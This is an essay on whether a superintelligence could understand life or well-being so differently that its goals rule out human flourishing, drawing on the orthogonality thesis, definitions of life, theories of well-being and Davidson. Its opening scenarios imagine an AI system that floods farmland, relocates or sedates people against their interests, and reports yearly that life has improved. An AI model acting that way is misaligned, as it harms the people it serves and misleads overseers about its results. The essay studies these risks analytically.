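# Could a superintelligence understand life so differently that its values rule out human flourishing?

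## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one yet, but philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about what such a system would want. Part of that argument is about whether it might understand being alive, and living well, so differently from people that its aims would leave no room for human flourishing. Human flourishing means people living lives that go well for them, which takes more than survival.

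Suppose a government puts a very capable system in charge of land, water and public health, and instructs it to look after life on Earth. The officials who wrote the instruction were thinking of forests and animals, and above all of themselves and their children. The system instead counts as life any chemistry that takes in energy and builds more of itself, and it counts life as doing well when there is more of that chemistry. By this measure, a warm pond thick with algae does better than a village. Over thirty years the system floods farmland, seeds the water and moves people into ever smaller settlements, and it reports each year that life on Earth has improved. In another version, the system agrees with people about which things are alive, but counts an organism as living well when its temperature and blood chemistry stay within narrow limits, which gives it a reason to keep everyone warm,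 fed and sedated.

The system could be right about every fact, including what the officials meant. It might even explain what the villagers would call a good life better than they could, but its plans do not depend on that answer. Understanding the problem requires separating what the system understands from what it wants, and everyday words are not much help with that.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it requires broad ability. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division and a chess program beats every grandmaster, but neither can plan a school trip. A superintelligence would outdo the best human planners, lawyers and engineers at their own work. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in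 general". This involves no moral judgment, so a burglar who plans well counts as intelligent.

A concept is a mind's way of grouping things. Someone with the concept of a bird groups penguins with sparrows and leaves out bats. The grouping does not always depend on looks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024) reports in *Concepts* that children reliably insist that a skunk which has come to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, crucial to inference, learning and decision-making, so a different grouping affects more than vocabulary. Someone who learns that one bird has hollow bones will expect the next bird to have them too, while a mind that grouped animals differently would expect them in different animals.

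Many apparent differences of concept are differences of information. Shea uses "concept" for the mental representation that refers to things in the world, and "conception" for the beliefs and images that come with it. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh muscle has a mistaken conception, since arthritis is a disease of the joints, but on a leading family of theories he and his doctor still have the same disease in mind. Likewise, a hunter and a pet-keeper call up different information when they think about birds. A rough test is whether the difference would survive if both parties knew the same facts. The man with the sore thigh will change his mind once his doctor has explained. Two biologists who agree on every fact about a virus but still disagree about whether to count it as alive differ in their concept of life, at least for borderline cases.

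An ontology is the set of kinds and relations a mind uses to describe the world. An estate agent describes a house by its bedrooms, floor area and street. A structural engineer describes the same building by its loads, beams and materials, and can account for every plank in the nursery without identifying the room as a nursery. An agent's ontology matters for its goals because, as de Blanc (2011) observes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the agent uses a model of the world to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its goal may refer to things in that model. A planner that represents only loads and beams can't follow an instruction to protect the nursery until someone translates it into those terms.

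"Value" has two meanings that are easily confused. A person's values are the things that person cares about, while the value of a thing is how good it is, regardless of who cares about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the second meaning by asking why it is good to help someone in need. The answer may be that it is good for people's needs to be met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. These reasons must eventually end at something that is good for its own sake, which philosophers say has intrinsic value. They disagree about which things have it. William Frankena's list of candidates, one of the longest, begins with life, so even its first item depends on what counts as alive. The list also includes consciousness, activity, health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and a good reputation.

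A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Money is the stock example of an instrumental goal, and the philosopher Leonard Dung uses it in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). People want money for what it buys. A mother who works overtime to pay for her son's music lessons wants the overtime for the money and the money for the lessons, but she may want her son's happiness for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog essay on Bostrom's book, describes a final goal as an agent's *raison d'être*, which everything else it does is meant to serve. Few people's goals are that orderly, but an artificial agent's might be.

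Wanting something for its own sake does not make it good. Bostrom imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The agent would want to do this for its own sake, even if nobody else saw any value in it. The example illustrates his orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have.

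### How developers train a language model

Most of the evidence about real systems comes from language models, AI systems that developers train to predict human text and then train further to behave in chosen ways. In the first stage, a training program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The underlying principle, as Shea explains it, is that the words that appear around a word can identify its meaning. After a very large number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it to imitate examples of good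 answers. They also have people, or other models working from written guidelines, compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers often use these comparisons to train a separate model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that score well more probable. The score may come from the scoring model or from a direct test, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers may write down principles for the model to follow, but whatever concept of life it has comes from all these adjustments, not from a definition of "alive" that someone entered by hand.

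### Concept, goal, conduct and harm

In the algae ponds case, the system has a strange concept of life, wants something that people do not want, and acts accordingly, and people suffer as a result. Two more ordinary cases show that any of the first three can occur without the next.

A vet and a farmer are looking at the same sick cow. They agree about what a cow is, and they agree that this one has an infected udder. The vet wants the animal to be well for its own sake. The farmer wants milk, and wants the milk in order to have a farm to hand on. Their final goals differ although their concept of a cow does not, and for the moment the difference does not show, because both of them want to treat the infection. Some years later the cow gives little milk. The farmer sends her to slaughter, where the vet would have left her in the field. Now the conduct differs too, and still no person has come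 to harm. (The cow might see it differently, and whether harm to animals belongs in the account is a fair question, but human flourishing is the subject here.)

In the second case, two neighbours have different theories of life. One holds that a living thing must belong to a line that reproduces and evolves, and the other that it must keep itself going by taking in energy and matter. They disagree about whether viruses are alive, and no further fact about viruses would settle the disagreement. Both have promised a friend to feed her cat while she is away, and both want to keep the promise, so either of them will feed the cat when it is their turn. Their concepts of life really differ, but this doesn't change what either of them wants or does here.

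Evidence about one of these things is therefore weak evidence about the others. If researchers found that a language model grouped fungi with animals and jellyfish with plants, they would learn something about its concepts but very little about its aims. Sharing a concept doesn't imply sharing aims either. A torturer may have exactly his victim's concept of pain, and his skill depends on it. Good conduct is also compatible with an unwelcome final goal as long as it happens to serve that goal, as the farmer's good treatment of the cow does while she gives milk.

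### The chain of claims

The worry that a superintelligence's understanding of life might rule out human flourishing rests on an argument with four premises.

1. A superintelligence's concepts, including its concepts of life and of a good life, could differ deeply from those of people.
2. Greater intelligence would not remove the difference. A system would not come to share human concepts, or to care about what people care about, merely by becoming smarter.
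3. People could not reliably specify their values to such a system or teach it to hold them.
4. The difference that remained would be of a kind that destroys human flourishing, and not one that people could live alongside.

Conclusion: a superintelligence could have values that rule out human flourishing.

Each premise needs its own defence. Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, which is close to the second premise, but he adds that it leaves open how hard it is to design a very advanced system with harmless final goals, and how dangerous harmful ones would be. Those questions belong to the third and fourth premises. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that we can know a combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible without knowing how easy it would be to build. So a reader can accept that a superintelligent sand-counter is possible and still think that competent engineers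 would never build one.

Some people find the second premise the least believable. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in a newspaper column, asks whether the highest levels of intelligence might favour cooperation, kindness and the reduction of suffering. He suspects that fears of domination project human evolutionary history onto machines that need not share it. A defender of the argument can reply that a machine without that history need not have inherited human kindness either. Whether highly intelligent minds would converge on kind values depends on what moral knowledge is and whether it motivates those who have it.

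The third premise covers two projects, which *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes. The first is to develop a set of values broad enough to guide a system in any situation, with rules for ranking those values. The second is to create artificial moral agents that share our values rather than merely comply with them. Someone might think the first is hopeless but still have hope for the second. The premise holds only if both fail, or fail too often to be relied on.

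The argument also concludes only that a superintelligence could have such values. To claim that it *probably* would, one must read each of the four premises as a prediction, estimate its probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates. If each estimate is 80 per cent, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Rejecting a premise rules out only this route to harm. A system with perfectly human concepts could still do great harm in other ways, for instance by serving a tyrant.

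### Why the question is practical in late 2026

Recent events in mathematics have made it harder to set this question aside as a puzzle about machines that nobody knows how to build. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its language model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. During the attempt, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model raised the proven minimum share of the zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

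On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the whole hypothesis. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof step by step. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had worked with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, as International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

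A system that excels at mathematics is not necessarily a superintelligence. Mathematics is unusual in that a program can check the answer, and nobody has a comparable program for checking whether a system has grasped what people mean by a life that goes well. But Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, argues that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI models from greatly surpassing people in every field. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes his list of what is still missing: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang's company sells AI, and one famous theorem is weak evidence for a claim about every field.

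## What it is to be alive and what it is for a life to go well

"Life" can mean being alive, or it can mean how well things go for whoever is living. A doctor who says that a patient is still alive means the first, and his sister means the second when she asks what sort of life he will have now. Moss and bacteria are alive too, but it is far from clear that life can go well or badly for moss. The system that built the algae ponds had an odd view of being alive, and the one that sedated the villagers had an odd view of living well.

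### Four ideas about being alive

*Reflections on Keywords* (Brack, 2025) reports that over 100 definitions of life exist and that they often conflict. Most build on one or more of four ideas. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman et al., 2025) collects 68 definitions from researchers in biology, physics, computing and other fields, several of which state these ideas clearly.

**Metabolism and self-maintenance.** An organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and maintain its body. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* cites the chemist Steven Benner's general definition of metabolism, the use of free energy (energy available to do work) to turn matter outside a thing into matter inside it, as a cow does with grass. Stricter definitions also require regulation. Francis Heylighen, one of the 68 experts, holds that a living system acts to compensate for changes around it that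 would otherwise threaten its upkeep. A cow grows a thicker coat for the winter, but a candle flame does nothing to compensate for a draught that could put it out.

**Evolution by natural selection.** NASA defines life as a "self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". A population evolves in this way when its members produce offspring that differ slightly, the differences are heritable, and some of them lead to more surviving offspring. The definition fits populations better than individuals. No single rabbit evolves, and a mule is almost always sterile, but both are alive. A defender can say that an individual counts as alive if it comes from an evolving lineage. The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry holds that an individual living system need not be a unit of evolution.

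The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term **autopoiesis**, meaning "self-making", for the process by which a living system keeps producing its own components. Their definition requires a network of processes whose products keep the network running and form the boundary that makes the system a unit. In a cell, enzymes help make the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react, and the reactions make more enzymes. A car factory doesn't meet the definition because it makes cars, not its own walls and robots. The definition doesn't require reproduction, so a sterile mule meets it.

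**Information.** The physicist Chris Adami says that "life is information that can replicate itself", and that a living population preserves its information for far longer than the material carrying it would last. The DNA in a dead animal soon breaks up, but organisms have preserved some genetic sequences for billions of years by copying them. On this view, the material matters little. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher and co-author of *What Lives?*, explicitly says in his own definition that life could exist on a computer.

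### Five hard cases

All four ideas count a cow as alive and a lump of granite as lifeless, but they differ on the cases below. The AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal. The column on evolution leaves out NASA's requirement that life be chemical, which would exclude both computer cases.

| Case | Metabolism and self-maintenance | Evolution by natural selection | Autopoiesis | Information |
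|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | No: it relies on the metabolism of the cell it infects | Yes, as a member of an evolving population | No: the host cell makes its parts | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes on a loose reading, no if regulation is required | No: one flame can light another, but they pass on no heritable differences | No: it does not produce the parts that keep it going | No |
| Frozen embryo | Not while frozen, though it may resume | Yes, through its lineage | Paused | Yes: its genes are intact |
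| Self-copying program | No: the computer supplies the power and people do the repairs | Yes, if the copies vary and some spread better | No, unless its running code counts as a body | Yes |
| AI agent | No: people maintain its hardware | Usually no: developers choose which versions to keep | No | Partly: its files can be copied, but usually by people |

Frozen embryos are the hardest case for definitions of life based on activity. Their chemistry has almost stopped, yet clinics thaw them and some become children. The obvious fix is to require only the capacity for metabolism. But a virus on a door handle also becomes active when it reaches a host cell, so the revised definition needs a reason to exclude viruses. One possible reason is that an embryo has its own metabolic machinery, while a virus has to use a cell's. That distinction is reasonable, but it was not part of the original definition.

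People who have never tried to define life recognise it by other signs. *Salient semantics* describes a study in which Beisbart and Reuter asked 102 laypeople for up to three features that characterise living beings or set them apart from other things. Growth came up in 47 per cent of the answers, breathing in 46, reproduction in 35 and nutrition in 31. Breathing came second, although none of the four ideas requires it and many bacteria live without oxygen. People probably form the everyday concept of life from animals and later extend it to other living things.

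### Whether life needs a definition

Some researchers think it is too early to define life. Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argue that a definition needs a theory behind it, and Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, explains the point with water. Defining water as a molecule of hydrogen and oxygen makes sense only within atomic theory. Without that theory, a chemist could still identify water by its freezing point, boiling point and density, but could not say what made it water. Researchers may likewise be able to list the signs of life without being able to say what makes something alive.

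A related worry is that all known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so biologists have only one example of life to generalise from. *Life's Mechanism* argues that a theory can start from little evidence and improve, as Darwin's did when genetics supported it. This reply works well for life on Earth but is weaker for life in general, because Darwin's success doesn't show which features of earthly organisms are accidents of their shared history.

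Other sceptics deny that there is anything to discover. *Origin of Evolution versus Origin of Life* calls the line between living and non-living systems arbitrary, and holds that calling a virus alive shows only which definition the speaker uses. The biologist Daniel McShea, one of the 68, expects life to be a matter of degree along many dimensions. He suggests that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks negligibly.

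Biologists do good research without a definition of life, even on viruses, as *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* points out. But anyone designing a space probe to search for life must assume some definition in order to decide what the probe should detect. An official who instructs a machine to protect life needs a definition for much the same reason.

### What 68 experts said

Bender and colleagues asked researchers whose published work bore on the question to each define life in about three sentences, or to argue that no definition was possible. Some answers were very short. The computer scientist Andy Adamatzky wrote, "Reproduction. with mutations." Chris Fields wrote, "To be alive is to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive."

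To compare the answers, the researchers used three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They showed each model two definitions at a time and asked for a number between −1, for incompatible frameworks, and 1, for full agreement. With 68 definitions there are 2,278 pairs. Each model scored every pair three times in each order, which gave 18 numbers per pair, and the researchers averaged these into a score *r*. They then converted the score into a distance:

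*d* = √(2(1 − *r*))

The distance between two definitions is 0 if they fully agree, about 1.41 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposed. A clustering program started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their most dissimilar members, one from each group. The researchers used the last grouping before merging began to combine clearly different ideas.

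In the 2025 preprint, the averaged scores grouped the definitions into eight clusters. The largest, with 24 definitions, describes living things as self-maintaining systems that pursue goals and process information. Another 21 definitions describe systems that organise themselves by using up energy. Eight focus on physical systems that reproduce, and three on self-copying information. Four express scepticism about definitions. Four more describe life as a pattern sustained through relationships, two emphasise movement and exchange, and the last two describe life as a category that comes from the observer. Bender and colleagues see signs of an emerging consensus in the two largest clusters, which together hold 66 per cent of the definitions.

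That grouping should be treated with caution because it depends heavily on which model does the scoring. In supplements to the version in the journal *Biological Theory*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) list seven clusters from Claude's scores alone. They list ten for Llama, where the preprint had said eleven, and one of the ten holds 32 of the 68 definitions. GPT-4o's scores gave eleven clusters, the largest with 16. Fields is in a cluster of two with Donald Hoffman, who thinks the boundary of life is an artefact of our senses, in all three groupings. But the biochemist Nick Lane is among the sceptics in Claude's grouping, those who stress energy in GPT-4o's, and those who see life as an evolving continuum in Llama's. In the preprint, the three models' groupings agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7 per cent of pairs.

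The models also wrote the cluster summaries, which contain mistakes. GPT-4o left Adamatzky's definition in a cluster by itself, and the summary that Bender and colleagues printed describes a biological process that passes genetic material to offspring. Adamatzky mentioned neither biology nor genes, and a self-copying program that mutates would satisfy his wording but not the summary. In another case, Claude counted themes across 23 definitions in a cluster of 25.

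Bender and colleagues say that they picked the experts by hand and that the sample doesn't represent any field. Two of the 68 definitions came from members of their own team. The method also compares wordings, and two experts with similar wordings could still disagree about whether a virus is alive. The variety of the answers is a more reliable finding. By their count, 54 per cent of the definitions treat life as a matter of degree, and 43 per cent make it depend at least partly on an observer. *What is (synthetic) life?*, a separate study of researchers in synthetic biology, also found several concepts of life within one field. Some of those interviewed relied on a list of properties, some saw life as a continuous process that nobody can define, some expected science to discover a general principle, and others thought that life depends on a subjective view.

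### What makes a life go well

Knowing that something is alive doesn't settle what would be good for it. Philosophers call what is good for a being its well-being, and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts theories of it into three kinds: hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists. The differences are clear if one imagines a very powerful agent that adopts one theory and pursues nothing else. Suppose it takes charge of a sixty-year-old baker, a widow with bad knees who is proud of her shop and has not spoken to her son for two years.

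**Hedonism** holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. On this view, knowledge and friendship are good for a person only because of the pleasure they bring. The theory easily explains why toothache is bad for a baby, who has no plans or opinions. An agent guided by it would start by treating the baker's knees, which she would welcome. It would then turn to her grief and her 4 a.m. starts, and the most reliable remedy for these might be a drug or a brain electrode that kept her in bliss until she died. If the agent cared about the total amount of pleasure in the world, it might even give her food and electricity to another creature that got more pleasure from them.

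Robert Nozick attacked hedonism with a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life. Hedonists reply that the refusal may reflect attachment to the life people already have. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked participants to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave, and many said they would stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, although people who want to stay in a familiar life may still care about more than pleasure.

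**Desire theories** say that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This respects the baker's own view of her life. If she would rather have sore knees and a shop than a comfortable bed and no shop, then the shop is better for her. But an agent could make her desires match the world by changing either one. It could try to persuade her son, which might take years and fail, or it could alter her brain so that she no longer minded. An agent that cared only about whether her desires were satisfied would choose whichever was easier. People sometimes do something similar to themselves, as when someone who has never had a chance to go to school stops wanting to.

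A common repair to desire theories is to count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. That rules out some simple tricks, but it gives the agent a great deal of authority, because the agent must decide what she would want. Desire theories also need a limit on which desires matter. In one of Parfit's examples, a traveller meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes she will recover. She does, long after he has forgotten her, and it is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better.

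**Objective-list theories** hold that some things are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are typical entries, and William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods includes other candidates. In *Normative Ethics* (1998), Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they have deceived him for years. Many people think his life went worse than he knew. A list that includes real friendship explains why, but hedonism has trouble doing so.

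The agent with the list might enrol the baker in evening lectures, find her three suitable friends and record her achievements, and she may hate all of it. The usual objection is that something can hardly be good for her if it doesn't appeal to her. Some philosophers answer by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or endorses it. That would rule out the lectures if she hated them, but the agent would still have to decide how much friendship makes up for a loss of knowledge, and such lists seldom include a way to weigh one good against another.

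**The capabilities approach**, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, asks what people are really able to do and be. A man who fasts and a man who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have had dinner. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) Nussbaum names ten central capabilities:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
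- emotional attachment
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- living with and for others, with self-respect
- concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum argues that a decent society must bring everyone up to a threshold in all ten capabilities, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. She offers this as an account of justice, and it leaves open what would make the baker's life best.

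An agent that pursued capabilities would fix the baker's knees if she agreed, offer a mediator and then leave her alone. Most people would prefer it to the other three. It could still go wrong by protecting her options too strictly, for example by stopping her from taking up dangerous climbs or joining a closed religious order because either might limit her later choices. Once she was above the threshold, it would have no reason to help her at all. The last capability on the list also limits the agent. If the baker and her neighbours cannot vote it out or overrule it, they lack control over their political environment, however well it treats them.

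In ordinary life these theories mostly agree. They all favour treating the knees, and they can all explain why a reconciliation would probably be good. A doctor and a social worker with different theories could work together for years without noticing the difference, because neither has the power or the wish to follow a theory to its limit. The theories lead to alarming results when an agent can do almost anything and cares about only one measure.

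### Foot and Thompson on forms of life

None of the theories so far depends on what it is to be alive. According to hedonism, a bacterium that feels nothing has no well-being, while a machine that felt pleasure would have some, whether or not it was alive. An older tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, holds instead that what is good for a living thing depends on the kind of living thing it is.

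Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) begins with sentences like those in nature films, such as "the wolf hunts in packs". They describe what Thompson calls a life-form, the way things of a certain kind live. They are not about any particular wolf, and they are not statistics, since it can be true that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies even if most mayflies die too early to breed.

Thompson thinks we need to have a life-form in mind even to say what is happening in an organism. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces. When a cell in a child's arm divides in much the same way, the child is growing. The chemistry may be almost identical, but the division plays a different part in the life of each. Thompson therefore doubts that a list of properties could define life, since reproduction, growth and nutrition already presuppose the idea of a living thing. He treats "life" as a basic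 category of thought that we use to pick out the properties on the list, whereas McShea objects to such definitions because he expects a continuum.

Philippa Foot builds an account of value on this in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with shallow, weak ones is defective. An owl that cannot see in the dark is also defective, although the same eyesight would be fine in a hen. Lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature matters to how the creature lives, so a bird is no worse for lacking a patch of colour that plays no role in its life. Foot evaluates human character in the same way. People depend on long-term cooperation and usually can't force one another to cooperate, so they need to be able to rely on promises. Someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore has a defect.

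Foot thinks human good includes more than survival and reproduction. She accepts that the inability to have children is a defect in a human body, but denies that this makes the choice to remain childless a bad one, because human good is different from the good of plants and animals. On her account, the baker's good involves work, grief, family and speech. An agent could not discover it by measuring the baker's temperature or studying the chemistry she shares with algae.

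The standard objection is that what is natural to a species need not be good. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, and this is part of how lions live. If violence towards outsiders or the domination of women helped some of our ancestors to leave more descendants, those traits seem to be human excellences by Foot's method. Biology strengthens the objection, because biologists often use the "function" of a trait to mean the effect that led natural selection to favour it, and selection is not directed at anyone's good.

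A defender of Foot first replies that life-form judgements describe how a kind of creature lives and what it needs in order to live that way, not what spread its genes in the past. The more important reply is that acting for reasons is part of the human life-form. A man who feels an urge to hit a stranger can ask whether he has a good reason to, which a lion cannot do before killing the cubs. Rosalind Hursthouse makes this central to her version of the view in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She argues that the characteristic human way of living is the rational way, so an impulse isn't good just because it is common.

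The reply deals with the lions, but it means that biology settles less about how to live than Foot hoped. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can still ask why it should take part when it could let the others do the work. It can't answer that question from facts about wolves. If reason decides which parts of our nature deserve our support, then most of the argument about how to live is about reasons rather than biology. This still leaves a more modest claim, that many human goods make sense only for creatures who have long childhoods, fragile bodies and a need for one another. An agent that knew nothing of this would misunderstand what a mother was worried about when her child was late home.

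### Disagreement without disaster

Whether something is alive is a separate question from whether things can go well or badly for it, so an agent could have an unusual view of which things are alive and an ordinary view of what is good for people, or the reverse. On a mental theory of well-being, moss is alive without having a life that goes well or badly, and a conscious machine might have well-being without being alive. On Foot's view, moss can do well or badly as moss. Some philosophers go further and hold that only living things have values of their own.

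People already disagree about what it is to be alive and what it is for a life to go well, but most still live together peacefully. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead because her brain had stopped functioning. Her family believed that she was alive. They moved her to New Jersey, where the law does not let doctors declare death on that basis against a patient's religious beliefs, and she remained on a ventilator there until 2018. The two states gave different legal answers to whether the same girl was alive, and the disagreement stayed peaceful. Disagreements about abortion have been much more bitter and have sometimes led to killings, but most people on either side still work together. People also disagree about how to live well, but a monk and a stockbroker who each think the other is wasting his life can still be decent neighbours.

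A different concept of life therefore doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be dangerous. But the monk and the stockbroker live under conditions that might not hold between a superintelligence and humans. Neither man can rearrange the other's life without his consent, both answer to the same courts, and both want to be left in peace. An agent with a strange concept of life could live alongside people just as peacefully if it also wanted them to run their own lives, or if people could stop it when it interfered.

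## Whether a mind could have concepts of value that we could not share

The monk and the stockbroker disagree about how to live, but they can understand each other. A superintelligence might differ from people much more than these two differ from each other, and philosophers disagree about how different two minds could be. Some think the idea of a mind whose concepts we could not understand at all makes no sense. Others describe minds that we could easily understand on most subjects, but that would apply a word like "good" to different things than we do.

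### Davidson against untranslatable minds

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too foreign to be "calibrated" with English, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that Whorf explained the Hopi ideas in English and that Kuhn described the older science in modern terms. Davidson accepted that languages and periods differ, but denied that we can make sense of the idea of a conceptual scheme, a whole system of categories, that is closed to us.

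1. If a mind had a wholly different scheme, we could not translate any significant part of its language into ours.
2. To count its sounds or marks as language, we must take it to have detailed beliefs and intentions.
3. We can find out what these are only by interpreting what it says.
4. We cannot begin to interpret it without assuming that it is right, by our lights, about most things.
5. So whenever we have grounds for calling something a speaker with beliefs, we can already translate much of what it says.

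Conclusion: we could never have grounds for saying that a mind had a wholly different scheme, and the idea has no clear meaning.

Davidson calls the assumption in step 4 charity. Suppose your friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in the position of the smaller one. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you assume he is right about nearly everything else, such as that there is a boat and that it is moving.

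Davidson argues that if an untranslatable scheme fit the world in its own way, it would have to be "largely true but not translatable", because a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. He then turns to the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth, which requires a theory to yield, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth in another language that is independent of translation.

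Imagine a superintelligence that runs a country's reservoirs. Its parts exchange strings of symbols that nobody can read. If engineers notice that one string comes before heavy rain and another goes with low water, they have begun to translate. If they work for years and can't match the strings with anything, then on Davidson's view they have no reason to think that the strings express beliefs. But the system still opens the sluice gates, and people downstream can drown whether or not it has beliefs, so Davidson's argument doesn't show that we would be safe from it.

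Thomas Nagel questions Davidson's conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to argue that no concepts are beyond their reach, and he would be wrong, because adults elsewhere understand general relativity. Humans might be in the same position relative to a superintelligence. We might still understand such a mind on some subjects, just as nine-year-olds can talk with adults about many things.

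Davidson considers a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't understand Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating, since we would have only their word for it and might have misunderstood them. In the AI version, each system in a series can explain the next, but we can't understand the last one. Here Davidson's reply seems weaker. If an intermediate system correctly predicts a thousand times that the last one is about to close a particular gate, we have some evidence that the intermediate system understands something we don't.

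Translation can also fail in part, and Davidson allows that we can identify such failures when they are "local enough", with successful translation all around them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2024) give an example in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. People in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data and traffic records, and identifies one crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. People can see that it sorts things into two groups, but none of their own categories divides things the same way.

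Davidson doubts that we can make clear sense of different conceptual schemes even when translation fails only partly, because no evidence can force us to attribute a difference to someone's concepts rather than their beliefs. The system with the algae ponds might have an odd concept of life, or it might falsely believe that all self-building chemistry is alive. Davidson may be right that nothing settles which description is correct, but the first premise requires only a stable difference in how the system classifies things, and that difference exists under either description.

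### Thick concepts and the next case

"Cruel" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams made the term "thick concept" standard in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). John McDowell had already used the idea in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) to argue that the description and the evaluation may be impossible to separate. The argument has five steps when applied to an outsider.

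1. The things people call cruel may have nothing in common that one can state without evaluating them.
2. People group them together because they share a concern, in this case roughly a concern for those who are at someone else's mercy.
3. An outsider without the concern has only past cases, described in neutral terms.
4. Many different rules fit the past cases and give different answers about new ones.
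5. So the outsider may be unable to tell what people will call cruel next.

Suppose a superintelligence has studied ten thousand cases labelled cruel or not cruel. A dentist who hurts a child to save a tooth isn't cruel, but a boy who wraps an empty box for his sister's birthday and films her face as she opens it probably is. The system tries the rule that cruelty means causing distress without a useful purpose. It then runs a care home, where a woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and each time it tells her that he died in March. Under the rule this isn't cruel, because the answer is accurate and she needs it to understand her situation, but most of her visitors would call it cruel by the second day.

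Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then largely agree about new ones. They argue that this would be a miracle if the cases had no pattern, and that another learner could pick up whatever pattern people have picked up. A defender of McDowell can answer that children don't start from neutral descriptions, since a child who learns the word "cruel" has usually already been laughed at. But Williams thought that an observer could learn to anticipate a community's use of a thick concept by imagining the community's point of view, without holding its values. A superintelligence could also predict what people would call cruel by studying the people, without imagining their point of view.

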